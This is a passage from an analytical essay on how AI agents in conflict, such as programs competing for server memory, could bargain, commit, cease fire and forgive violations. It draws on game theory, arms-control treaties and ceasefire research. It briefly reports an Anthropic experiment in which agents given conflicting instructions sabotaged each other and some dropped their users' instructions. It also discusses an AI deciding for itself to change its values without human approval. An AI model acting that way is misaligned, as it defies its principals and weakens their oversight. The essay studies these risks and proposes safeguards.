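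DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, because they may be wrong about each other's commitments. In the server example, the memory is worth 100, and fighting is worth 50 to A and 25 to B. Suppose A binds itself to accept no less than 70. Before learning this, B binds itself to accept no less than 45. Their demands add up to 115, which is more than the memory is worth, so they fight even though neither has misjudged the odds.

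The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. It assumes that every commitment is fully believable, that the agents have no private information, and that only two agents interact, so reputation plays no part. It is a framework for asking questions about bargaining and does not predict how often such clashes would happen.

### Making a failed bargain cheaper

Agents that can't be sure of reaching a deal can still agree in advance to make failure less harmful. Suppose both programs add the same clause before they bargain: "If our demands clash, we split the memory 60 to 40 instead of fighting." A still demands 70, B still demands 45, and the bargain still fails. But A now gets 60 instead of 50, and B gets 40 instead of 25.

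This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every agent at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), calls programs with such a clause renegotiation programs. They follow their original strategy unless a conflict arises, and then each proposes a better outcome and accepts it if the proposals match. The agents have to agree on the fallback, but not on what a fair deal would be. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni and colleagues study how to build these programs. According to the agenda, they found conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and would do at least as well as if it had given in completely. Here that would guarantee A at least 55 and B at least 30.

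A surrogate goal does something similar for threats. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If Bob's agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing. If the agent cared just as much about her burning only $95, Alice would lose less too.

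Alice has to believe that the agent has this goal, and the agent has to act on it consistently. Oesterheld and colleagues tested the second requirement on 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Instructing a language model to treat the two alike worked much worse than fine-tuning it (training it further on examples) or using a three-step procedure. In that procedure, the model uses a separate prompt for each step. It first checks whether the message threatens the surrogate goal, then translates the threat into an ordinary one, and finally decides how to respond, using a prompt that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects on the model's other behavior. All the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, an old model, so newer ones may need less help.

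An agent that loses little when talks fail has less reason to compromise. With the 60–40 clause in place, A will turn down any offer below 60, although without the clause it would gain from anything above 50. An opponent may therefore refuse to add the clause unless it can see that the other side won't demand more as a result. The agenda lists how to guarantee this as an open problem.

### Threats and commitment races

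The same devices make threats credible. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out the window wins, because the other can only swerve or crash. Similarly, A could bind itself to fight unless it gets 74 of the 100 units of memory. B would get 26 by giving in and 25 by fighting, so it would give in, and A would take nearly all the gain from peace.

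Whether this benefits A depends on how often B gives in. Suppose A could get 62.5 by splitting the gain evenly, and gets 50 from the fight if B refuses. Demanding 74 is then better on average only if B gives in more than 52% of the time. A population of agents known to refuse such demands would therefore discourage them, though an agent that refuses does worse than if it had given in.

Bargainers also have a reason to commit before they have thought things through. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents that choose only by expected consequences will want to commit as early as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. An agent that commits first can influence the choices of agents that learn of its commitment later. But two agents may each commit before learning about the other, and their commitments may conflict even if neither agent is greedy.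 In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different formulas for a fair division. Each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up in all-out war.

One objection is that clever agents would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit while they still know too little to choose well. Another objection is that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that software can bind itself more easily than a person can, just by changing its code, and that powerful AI systems may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. The argument is theoretical, and Kokotajlo doesn't claim to be certain that the problem is serious.

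Making commitments conditional helps less than it seems to, because opponents can exploit the condition. An agent could demand 60% unless its opponent has made an incompatible commitment, but as CLR's agenda points out, an opponent that knows this can demand more. Renegotiation clauses avoid this problem because they change only what happens after a clash, not the demands themselves. An administrator could also hold every commitment for ten seconds before it became binding and let the agents withdraw any that clashed. This would prevent accidents caused by slow messages, although each agent would then want to be the last to decide whether to withdraw.

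### What agents can verify today

An opponent can rely on a conditional promise only as far as it has evidence that the agent is bound by it. Publishing source code isn't enough, because the agent may be running a different program. With a language-model agent, the opponent would also need to know the model's weights, its instructions and the tools it can use, all of which the agent's principal can change. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld too doubts that anyone can prove things about many real programs, and both regard the proof-based results as a somewhat metaphorical model of agents that have good beliefs about each other.

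The standards that agents now use to communicate check much less than this. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) examines Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google announced in 2025 and that more than 150 organizations have adopted. Agents can identify themselves with signed cards, but the protocol doesn't check whether they bargain honestly or efficiently. Albayaydh and Zhao propose adding software that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it. In trials with two language models, this software made the results more consistent. It can block an offer that breaks the rules, but it can't make an agent keep a promise.

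| What the opponent wants to know | What it can check now | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the promise | A signature | Whether that agent will keep it |
| Whether the deposit exists | Confirmation from whoever holds it | Whether the holder will judge attacks fairly |
| Which program is running | On some hardware, a fingerprint of the loaded software signed by the processor | What the program will do, and whether another copy is running elsewhere |
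| How the model tends to behave | Its answers to test questions | Whether it behaves the same way in a real conflict |

Of these, the deposit is the easiest to rely on, because the opponent doesn't need to understand the agent's code. But a deposit deters only an agent that responds to incentives. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials, while the other did so in only one. Similarly, an agent might attack even though it would lose its deposit, so its opponent should test how it responds to penalties before relying on a deposit.

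### Binding promises and human correction

A promise that nobody can revoke may prevent people from correcting an agent that has made a mistake. The database program might agree to a long ceasefire without noticing that its opponent is using the time to copy customer records. The program's principal would have to cancel the promise to stop the copying, but if the principal can cancel it at will, the opponent has little reason to trust the promise.

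Rules that protect human control can also block useful commitments. CLR's agenda gives the example of developers who forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a conflict had cut the AI off from people, it could not adopt a surrogate goal that would make the conflict less harmful. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach anyone. This would leave the AI to judge when the exception applies, so it seems safer for people to decide on any surrogate goal before they deploy the AI.

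To make a ceasefire binding, a principal only has to give up the power to order new attacks. The principal can keep the power to shut the agent down at any moment, because an agent that isn't running can't attack, provided that the shutdown also ends every script the agent has started. With a deposit, the principal can still order new attacks but has to pay for doing so. A program that requires an exact match is a worse choice, since any correction to its code would restart the fight. The agents can also limit the harm from a mistake by making each promise short, for example ten minutes with an option to renew. A principal who discovers the copying then has to wait at most ten minutes before ordering the agent to respond.

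## Who may agree, and how the order to stop reaches every process and weapon

An agent may judge an offer correctly and trust its opponent but lack the authority to accept. The database program's principal asked it to keep a shop running, and a ceasefire that leaves the shop short of memory may give up what the principal wanted most. In Anthropic's server experiment, described in a later section, some agents made peace by dropping their users' instructions. Once someone with the authority to accept does so, the order to stop must still reach everything the agent has started.

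### How much authority to give an agent

A principal can let its agent accept a ceasefire on its own, accept only a reversible pause while it asks a human, or only pass the offer on. Similarly, in armies, a local commander can usually agree to a few hours' truce to collect the wounded, but a general armistice needs the approval of the government or the high command.

The best choice depends on how quickly the principal answers and how much work a mistake would lose. Suppose the database program loses 1 unit of work per minute of fighting, and its principal takes 20 minutes to answer. The principal would refuse one in ten of the offers that the program would accept. Wrongly accepting a ceasefire loses 100 units, while wrongly pausing for 20 minutes loses 15.

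| What the agent may do | Average cost per offer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accept alone | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | The principal hears of a bad deal too late |
| Pause and ask | 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 | The opponent can use the pause to recover |
| Pass the offer on | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | The fighting continues, and the offer may lapse |

With these numbers, the principal must answer within about 11 minutes for the agent to lose less by passing the offer on than by accepting it alone. The agent loses least by pausing, but only as long as it can return to roughly its previous position. In the earlier example where A could withstand a 20-minute pause but not a 30-minute one, a principal who took half an hour to answer would be too late. Such a principal could approve some terms in advance, for example any ceasefire of under an hour that requires the opponent to release memory first.

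A pause also needs a rule for what happens if the principal doesn't answer. If fighting resumes, a missed message can restart a war, but if the pause continues, silence counts as consent. It seems best for the agreement to state when the pause ends, so that neither side mistakes a resumption for a surprise attack. The principal should also limit how many pauses the agent may grant, or an opponent could keep the agent idle by sending repeated offers.

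Agents in Anthropic's experiment sometimes did something like this on their own. Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each Other* quotes a passage from the study in which agents that had arranged a truce removed their hostile code and asked a human to intervene.

### Speed and legitimacy

Proper authority, a traditional condition for a just war, is another reason to involve a human. Phillips (2021) argues in *The Automation of Authority* that a weapon that starts a war on its own violates this condition. A society should be able to veto a war that others fight in its name, and it can't veto an attack that a machine has already begun. Permission given in advance does not restore the veto. Phillips leaves open whether the law should keep the requirement of proper authority.

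Phillips writes about how wars start, and the argument only partly applies to ceasefires. A principal can usually order the fighting to resume after an unwanted ceasefire but can't undo an unwanted war. The veto can therefore come later, as long as the agent hasn't permanently given anything up in the meantime.

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes banning weapons that choose their own targets, with an exception for some defenses against incoming missiles and shells. Even those defenses should wait for a human decision for as long as safety allows, and a commander who lacks the information to judge an attack must hold fire. This approach requires human approval to attack but not to stop, which supports letting an agent pause and ask a human.

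A UN draft might rule out giving a weapon more authority than that. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, calls on states to ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention. Accepting an indefinite ceasefire by itself would arguably be such a change, but holding fire for ten minutes probably would not.

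### New Orleans and Lubang

American and British negotiators signed a peace treaty in Ghent on December 24, 1814. On January 8, 1815, while news of the treaty was still crossing the Atlantic, British troops attacked New Orleans, and about 2,000 of them were killed, wounded or captured. Earlier news would not have ended the war, because the treaty ended hostilities only once both governments had ratified it, which the United States did in February. The negotiators had no authority to order an immediate ceasefire, and no ship could have carried such an order to New Orleans in time.

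The treaty allowed for slow news at sea. Each side had to return any ship it captured off most of the North American coast more than 12 days after ratification, or in the most distant waters more than 120 days after. On June 30, 1815, after even the longest deadline had passed, the American sloop *Peacock* met a British brig near Java. The British commander said the war was over. The American captain suspected a trick and opened fire, then gave the brig back after confirming the news.

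Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer, fought on for 29 years after Japan surrendered in 1945. Leaflets announcing the end of the war reached his group on the Philippine island of Lubang within months, but the group thought they were an enemy trick. Onoda stopped in March 1974, when a former commander flew in and canceled his original orders in person. By then the group had killed as many as 30 people. A ceasefire order can fail in the same way as the news of Japan's surrender, by reaching a fighter who does not accept it.

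If a process obeys only orders signed with one particular key and the owner loses that key, the process could keep fighting after a ceasefire, as Onoda did after Japan surrendered. But if the process obeys any message telling it to stop, its opponent can switch it off. A designer could let several parties order a stop, such as the agent, its principal and the server's administrator, but let only the principal order the fighting to resume. Then losing one key would not keep the process fighting, though an opponent would have more keys to try to steal.

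### Reaching every process

An agent that has been fighting for days may have started far more than it is now running.

| What may go on fighting | Why it could miss the order | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate agents | They have their own instructions and may have started other agents | Each confirms the stop for itself and for everything it started |
| Scheduled jobs | They are not running yet, so they can't receive a message | Each job checks for a ceasefire before it runs |
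| Copies on other machines | They may be disconnected or switched off | Their permission to attack expires |
| Launched weapons | They may have no receiver | A recall link, or a ceasefire that starts after they have landed |

Small failure rates matter when an agent has many processes. If it has 40, and each independently has a 99% chance of receiving the order, the chance that all of them receive it is only about 67%. To avoid promising a ceasefire it can't keep, the agent can first ask every process to confirm that it is ready to stop at noon, and accept the ceasefire only when all have confirmed. If a process doesn't answer, the agent can tell the opponent which one is missing, so that the opponent can block it and won't mistake its next attack for a betrayal.

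An order to stop cannot reach processes that the agent has forgotten, so the agent needs a register of everything it starts. The register should record what each process does, where it runs and when it will end. After a ceasefire, the opponent needs only the entries for processes that could still harm it. Sharing the whole register would reveal how the agent fights.

Records can also help settle disputes about late attacks. Gubrud and Altmann suggest sealed recording devices on both the operator's console and the weapon. The state would keep the full record of each attack, while an independent organization would hold the time of the command and a short code computed from the record. Changing even one bit of the record would change the code, so the state could not alter the record unnoticed. Gubrud and Altmann designed this scheme to prove that a human had ordered each attack, but it would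 also show whether the command came before or after a ceasefire began.

### Stopping by default

An agent can stop every attacking process without finding them all if each one stops when its permission expires. Suppose that permission lasts one minute and the agent keeps renewing it. Once the agent ends the renewals, every process loses its permission within a minute, including those the agent has forgotten or can't reach.

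If processes need a renewal signal to keep attacking, an opponent can also stop them by jamming that signal. A recall signal avoids this weakness because processes keep attacking until they receive an order to stop. Processes with a fixed lifetime stop without any signal.

| Design | If the opponent jams the signal during the war | If the signal fails during a ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring permission | The agent's attacks stop while the opponent's continue | Attacks end when the permission runs out |
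| Recall signal | The agent's attacks continue | Attacks continue and break the ceasefire |
| Fixed lifetime | Nothing changes, but the agent must keep replacing what expires | Attacks continue until the lifetime ends |

An agent loses less attack time to jamming when each permission lasts longer. If the opponent can jam for 10 minutes at a time, an agent with one-minute permissions loses up to 9 minutes of attacks per jam. With 15-minute permissions it loses none, but a process that has lost contact could keep attacking for 15 minutes after a ceasefire begins. In general, an agent is immune to jamming only if its permissions last at least as long as the opponent can jam, so some of its processes could stop at least that late.

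Combining the designs reduces this problem. The agent can send a recall signal to stop most of its processes at once and rely on expiry for the rest. With 40 processes and a 99% chance of reaching each, fewer than one, on average, would keep running until its permission expired. The permission should cover only attacks, so that an agent can still defend itself if the opponent jams its signal.

An opponent has a reason to block renewals, since this halts attacks against it without an agreement. Blocking a recall signal would only prolong the attacks, so recall signals are more at risk from faulty equipment and from third parties that want the fighting to continue than from the opponent.

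The UN draft leaves the choice of design open, saying that states should ensure that operators can deactivate autonomous weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves. A weapon with only a recall link would meet that standard even if an enemy could jam the link. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged the experts' final text a sufficient basis for negotiating binding rules. But a conference in November 2026 failed to launch negotiations, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains unsettled.

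### The rules for mines

Binding rules of this kind already exist for land mines, which can go on killing long after a ceasefire. *Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines delivered by artillery or aircraft to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. If a full 10% fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable 99% of those.

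The backup is self-deactivation, in which the mine stops working for good when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. This is more dependable than a mechanism that has to act at the right moment. A principal could give an agent a prepaid computing budget for attacks, which would run out the same way unless someone added to it.

Mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same limits unless troops mark and monitor the area and keep civilians out with a fence or similar barrier. The troops must also clear the mines before abandoning the area, or hand it to another state's forces that accept the responsibility. A similar rule for software would let a process run without an expiry date only while somebody was watching it. The rules are looser for anti-vehicle mines delivered from a distance, which need self-destruction or self-neutralization only "to the extent feasible".

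*Amended Protocol II* also requires each side to record where it has laid mines. When active hostilities end, the sides must clear or secure the mines without delay. According to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), whichever government controls the territory is responsible for clearing them. A side must share its records of mines in areas it no longer controls, but it may withhold them while either side's forces remain in the other's territory.

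These limits protect civilians from mines that armies leave behind, but they are far too slow to make a ceasefire work by themselves. If an army scattered 10,000 mines the day before a ceasefire began, nearly all of them could lawfully stay live for another four weeks. Agents that fight in milliseconds would need limits of seconds or minutes. Like the mine rules, those limits could set a maximum failure rate and require a backup that works in a different way.

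### Would autonomous weapons make wars harder to end?

Roff (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality*, argues that autonomous weapons would make a war harder to settle, and that even a state defending itself should therefore not plan to fight with them. A state must weigh the harm and good of the whole war, not just its first round. Sending machines to kill signals to the enemy that its people are not worth risking a soldier for. Roff expects this to breed hatred, as American drone strikes did in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and expects the hatred to make the war zero-sum, so that it can end only in total defeat or surrender. Such hatred would narrow the bargaining range in the same way as spite between agents.

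Roff calls the argument conjectural, and the evidence for it is indirect. Roff cites counts showing that 67 of 104 wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement, while two-thirds of civil wars ended in surrender or destruction, and expects wars with autonomous weapons to be more like civil wars because of the hatred involved. But civil wars may be hard to settle for other reasons, such as the danger of disarming without an outside guarantor.

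Phillips replies that any imbalance in numbers, position or technology breeds resentment, and that many modern wars are already so unequal that autonomous weapons might add little. Phillips adds that a state with a just cause need not care so much about its enemy's opinion. This may help justify the war, but it doesn't make the enemy more willing to stop.

Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, object to a wider group of arguments, mainly the claim that autonomous weapons would make wars more frequent. They hold that nobody can reliably calculate how the conduct of one war will affect the length and severity of later ones, and that new weapons change what war is, so comparisons with earlier wars may mislead. If they are right, neither Roff nor defenders of autonomous weapons can show whether the weapons would prolong wars.

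Roff's argument depends on human resentment, so it could apply to the principals of two programs fighting over a server, but not directly to the programs. An agent that must ask its principal before accepting a ceasefire will keep fighting if an angry principal refuses, even when both sides would gain by stopping. Weapons that miss the order to stop could prolong a war more directly, because an enemy still under attack can't easily tell whether the order failed to arrive or the other side broke its promise.

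## Keeping a ceasefire through accidents and violations

Something will probably go wrong during a ceasefire, even if both sides stop every process they know about. An agent that ignores every violation lets its opponent attack without consequence, but retaliating at full force each time can restart the fighting over an accident such as a crashed job.

### The threat behind a truce

Ceasefires between states depend on reciprocity, as Fortna argues in *Interstate Peacekeeping* (2004). Each side stays peaceful as long as the other does, and answers an attack in kind. For this to work, peace must be worth more in the long run than a successful attack, each side must be able to detect an attack in time to respond, and accidents must not set off a cycle of retaliation.

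The Prisoner's Dilemma puts a number on the first of these conditions. With the payoffs used earlier, permanent retaliation (fighting forever after a single attack) deters A if its discount factor γ is at least 0.5. In general, the condition is

γ ≥ (attack − peace)/(attack − war)

where "attack" is the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent (5 here), "peace" is the payoff when both stop (3), and "war" is the payoff when both fight (1).

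A round lasts as long as the victim takes to notice an attack and respond, so slow detection weakens the threat of retaliation. Suppose the contest has a 10% chance of ending each hour, perhaps because one team moves its program to another server. If B responds within an hour, γ is 0.9. If B takes seven hours, γ is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and even permanent retaliation no longer deters A.

Threats milder than permanent retaliation work only on more patient opponents. If B plays tit-for-tat, copying A's previous move, A can attack once, accept one act of retaliation and return to peace, which earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 each time. A is deterred only if 3 + 3γ is at least 5, so γ must be at least ⅔. If nobody ever attacks by mistake, permanent retaliation therefore looks like the better threat.

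### What accidents do to retaliation

Suppose two agents each have a 1% chance per round of attacking by mistake, and each responds to any attack by retaliating forever. Their peace would last about 50 rounds on average, with only a 13% chance of reaching round 100, and the first accident would end it permanently. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) likewise notes that an opponent's errors will eventually turn this strategy, usually called "Grim", into one of constant attack.

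Tit-for-tat does only somewhat better. Suppose A attacks by mistake in round 1, while B stops. In round 2, B retaliates, and A stops because B stopped in round 1. In round 3, A attacks because B attacked in round 2, while B stops. They keep alternating attacks, and each averages 2.5 per round.

Only another mistake can end this feud. If the agent whose turn it is to attack stops instead, both stop and peace returns. If the agent whose turn it is to stop attacks instead, both attack and go on attacking. These two mistakes are equally likely. A further mistake during either peace or war starts the feud again. In the long run, the agents spend a quarter of their time at peace, half in the feud and a quarter at war:

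¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

In the long run, the agents would do just as well on average by tossing coins. Making accidents rarer delays the decline but doesn't raise this long-run average. If each agent errs once in 1,000 rounds, the first accident comes after about 500 rounds on average, so a short truce may well pass without one.

### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat forgives some attacks at random. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes this randomness as a way to be generous without becoming easy to exploit. The question is how often an agent can safely forgive.

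Let g be the chance that B forgives an attack, and suppose A is very patient, so that γ is close to 1. If A attacks once and then stops, it gains 2 now. With probability 1 − g, B retaliates, and A gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round. The attack doesn't pay as long as

2 ≤ 3(1 − g)

so g can be at most ⅓. B must also deter an opponent that attacks in every round. That opponent would get 5 whenever B forgives and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4g on average, which is no more than 3 as long as g is at most ½. The first limit is stricter, so B can forgive up to a third of attacks.

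The limit is lower for less patient opponents. At γ = 0.9, B can forgive only about 26% of attacks, and at γ = ⅔ it can forgive none. The limit also falls when peace is less valuable. If mutual peace were worth 2.6 instead of 3, even a very patient opponent would exploit an agent that forgave more than about 8% of attacks.

Contrite tit-for-tat assigns blame instead of forgiving at random. An agent that attacks by mistake accepts one retaliation without answering it, and then both sides return to peace. Each agent loses 1 point over the two rounds, because it gets 5 in one and 0 in the other instead of 3 in each. But both agents must agree on who attacked first. If agent B wrongly believes that agent A attacked, B will retaliate and think this is justified, while A will think it is unprovoked. They then fall into the same feud as two agents playing ordinary tit-for-tat.

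The table compares these rules with two others. In each case, the two agents follow the same rule and err in 1% of rounds. An agent using tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two attacks in a row. An agent using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if it got 3 or 5 and switches if it got 0 or 1.

| Rule | After one accidental attack | Long-run average | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | War for good | About 1 | One accident ends the truce |
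| Tit-for-tat | Alternating attacks until another error | 2.25 | It can't end a feud |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of war, then peace | 2.95 | With these payoffs, an impatient opponent gains by attacking |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = ⅓ | Two acts of retaliation on average | 2.97 | The right g depends on the opponent's patience |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | One act of retaliation | 2.98 | Both sides must agree on who attacked |
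| Tit-for-two-tats | No retaliation | 2.99 | An opponent that attacks every other round averages 4 |

Tit-for-two-tats has the highest average only because both agents in the comparison are honest. The last four rules differ little compared with the gap between them and the first two, so an agent's designer should probably choose among them by considering how each could be exploited. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) reports similar results from simulations of a Prisoner's Dilemma where players get occasional chances to revise their moves. Limited retaliation outperformed permanent retaliation, and its advantage grew as errors became more common.

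### How people handle errors

People seem to become more patient with attacks when they know that some are accidental. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. In the main versions, the computer had a 1/8 chance of reversing each move. Players learned when the computer reversed their own move, but not when it reversed their partner's, so they could not tell whether a partner's attack was deliberate.

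The researchers varied how much a peaceful move helped the other player relative to its cost. Players cooperated 49–61% of the time where the benefit was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with 32% where it was not. In the games where it was high enough, players stayed peaceful in 63–77% of the rounds right after their partner's first attack, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. They were also somewhat more willing to return to peace after cooperation had broken down, at 18–33% of rounds compared with 6–28%.

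Few players used plain tit-for-tat. Players using the most common cooperative strategies retaliated only after two or three attacks, and not all of them then returned to peace. About 65% of players used strategies that depended on more than the previous round, compared with 28% in games without errors. Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones in the versions of the game where cooperation was an equilibrium.

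Despite the players' patience, frequent errors reduced cooperation. At the highest benefit, players cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% with an error rate of 1/16, and 59% with a rate of 1/8. In every version, a substantial number of players seemed to attack all the time, which Fudenberg and colleagues attribute to incomplete learning. The main result appears to be solid. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that a 2016 replication succeeded. But the players began each game at peace with a stranger, and preserving cooperation in that situation may be easier than trusting an opponent they have just been fighting.

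### Tit-for-tat for complicated contests

These rules assume that each agent can recognize an attack when it happens. That is hard on a server, where an agent takes thousands of small actions and many of them hurt an opponent only later. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) describes a method called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which measures how much a partner gains from an action instead of labeling the action as peaceful or hostile. The paper is early work, first released in 2017, but it gives an unusually complete procedure for retaliating and then forgiving.

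Before the contest, the developer trains two policies by self-play. In one training run, each agent receives the sum of both agents' rewards, which produces a cooperative policy. In the other, each agent receives only its own reward, which in these games produces a selfish policy. During the contest, the agent switches between them:

1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. After each action by its partner, it estimates how much the partner gained by departing from the cooperative policy. This is the debit.
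3. It adds the debit to a running total.
4. If the total rises above a threshold, it uses the selfish policy for k steps, with k chosen so that the partner loses more than it gained.
5. It resets the total to zero and returns to the cooperative policy.

If s is the current state, a is the partner's action and a\* is the action the cooperative policy would have chosen, the debit is

D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a\*)

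where Q(s, a) is the total reward the partner can expect if it takes action a now and both sides cooperate afterward. The running total is W, and the punishment phase has to satisfy

V(cooperate) − V(k steps of punishment, then cooperate) > αW

where V is the partner's expected total reward and α is a number above 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one attack gives a debit of 5 − 3 = 2. If α is 1.5, the punishment must cost the partner more than 3. At γ = 0.9, one round of mutual fighting costs 2 and two rounds cost 2 + 1.8 = 3.8, so the agent fights for two rounds and then stops.

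The agent estimates the debit by running many simulated copies of the game. Half start with the partner's real action and half with the cooperative one. The debit is the difference in the partner's average reward between the two halves. If the partner does something unexpected but harmless, the debit averages zero and the agent keeps cooperating.

Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that this threat is strong enough if, in every state, permanent cooperation is worth more to the partner than permanent conflict by at least a little over d\*/δ. Here d\* is the most the partner could ever gain from a single departure, and δ is its discount factor. Under this condition, the partner does best to cooperate whenever the agent does. Two sides that start in peace stay there, and two that start in a punishment phase eventually return to peace. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the condition becomes 2/(1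 − δ) > 2/δ, so δ must be above 0.5. This is essentially the same limit as for permanent retaliation, but the agent can make peace again after retaliating.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows both policies and their values exactly, that nobody makes mistakes, and that a partner can't do better during punishment than by playing the selfish policy. The threshold is a practical way to handle errors and has no such guarantee.

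The researchers tested the method in two games. In Coins, two players move around a small board and collect colored coins. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. The table gives average points, and its last column shows how much more a partner earned by always cooperating than by playing selfishly.

| Agent's strategy | Against a copy of itself | Against a selfish agent | Partner's gain from cooperating |
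|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −56 | −41 |
| Selfish | 2 | 2 | −58 |
| Permanent retaliation | 2 | 2 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 | 33 |

Only amTFT made cooperation the better choice for its partner. Permanent retaliation did as badly as selfishness, even when both agents used it, because it treated any unexpected action, even a harmless one, as an attack. In a further test, a selfish agent that was still being trained learned to cooperate when its partner used amTFT and to take every coin when its partner always cooperated.

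The other game was Atari Pong, altered so that a player who scored gained 1 point and the opponent lost 2. Two amTFT agents scored −2, nearly matching the −1 of two cooperative agents, while two selfish agents scored −7. The evidence that amTFT rewards cooperation is weaker in Pong, because the paper's summary reports that the partner gains 2.5 points by cooperating, but its full results show no gain.

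A program on a real server would struggle to use amTFT as it stands, because it would need a simulator of the contest and a good estimate of its opponent's rewards. If the agent overestimates the debit by 0.01 at every step, a perfectly peaceful partner's estimated debit reaches a threshold of 5 after 500 steps. Raising the threshold delays this but lets a dishonest partner gain more before punishment begins. The method also defines cooperation as maximizing the two sides' total reward, which may be unacceptable to an agent whose opponent would get most of it. The next section covers later methods, in which agents discover reciprocity through learning.

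### What makes ceasefires between people last

One test of whether monitoring helps is Fortna's study of 48 ceasefires between pairs of states from 1946 to 1997, 21 of which ended in another war before 1998. Unarmed monitors were present in 26 cases and armed peacekeepers in 8. War resumed in more than half of the cases with monitors or peacekeepers and in a fifth of the others, so at first sight the monitors and peacekeepers seem to have done harm.

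But outsiders tend to send monitors and peacekeepers where peace is fragile. Many of the wars that got neither had ended in a clear victory, after which the loser could hardly fight again. Fortna therefore compared cases while adjusting for how decisively the war ended, the two states' earlier disputes, the balance of power and several other factors. With these adjustments, unarmed monitors cut the risk of another war by about 85% and armed peacekeepers by about 90%. The size of the mission made no measurable difference.

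These percentages are less certain than they look because they come from 48 cases, 19 of them Arab–Israeli, and depend on whether the adjustments capture everything that made some ceasefires harder to keep. New missions were also less common after wars that threatened a state's survival, which complicates the pattern of deployment. *Why Peace endures* (Caplan, 2017) reports a smaller effect from Fortna's research on civil wars, in which UN peacekeeping reduced the risk of breakdown by about half between the end of the Cold War and 1999.

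Monitors can help keep a ceasefire even if they are unarmed and can't stop an army. They can find out who attacked first, which matters because an aggressor usually claims to be retaliating. They also let a government respond to a minor violation by filing a complaint and waiting for an investigation, instead of ignoring it or shooting back. They bring local commanders together after a skirmish, when neither wants to look weak by calling the other. A state's decision to admit monitors is also evidence of its intentions, because a state that plans to attack has more reason to keep them out.

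Fortna finds in *Peace Time* that demilitarized zones, commissions for resolving disputes and outside guarantees can also help maintain peace. She finds that states usually invest more in peace when it is hardest to keep, which would make strong agreements look less effective than they are. This is evidence against the objection that strong agreements only appear to work because the states that sign them are already committed to peace.

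*Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2023) covers 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts across 66 countries between 1989 and 2020. The dataset records each ceasefire's participants, purpose, scope and end date. Monitored ceasefires tend to last longer in civil wars too, according to *Understanding Ceasefires*, and PeaceRep's *Ceasefire monitoring* (2021) calls the difference significant. But only a minority of ceasefires are monitored, and these may differ from the rest in other ways. Some may be unusually hard to keep, while others may involve parties that accept monitors because they already intend to comply.

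More participants make a ceasefire harder to keep. Braithwaite and Butcher found in *Muddying the Waters* (2023) that ceasefires in African civil wars failed sooner when more organizations actively opposed the government and when those organizations were more divided. A truce between two programs could also fail sooner if each had dozens of subordinate agents, or if a third program on the server kept attacking both.

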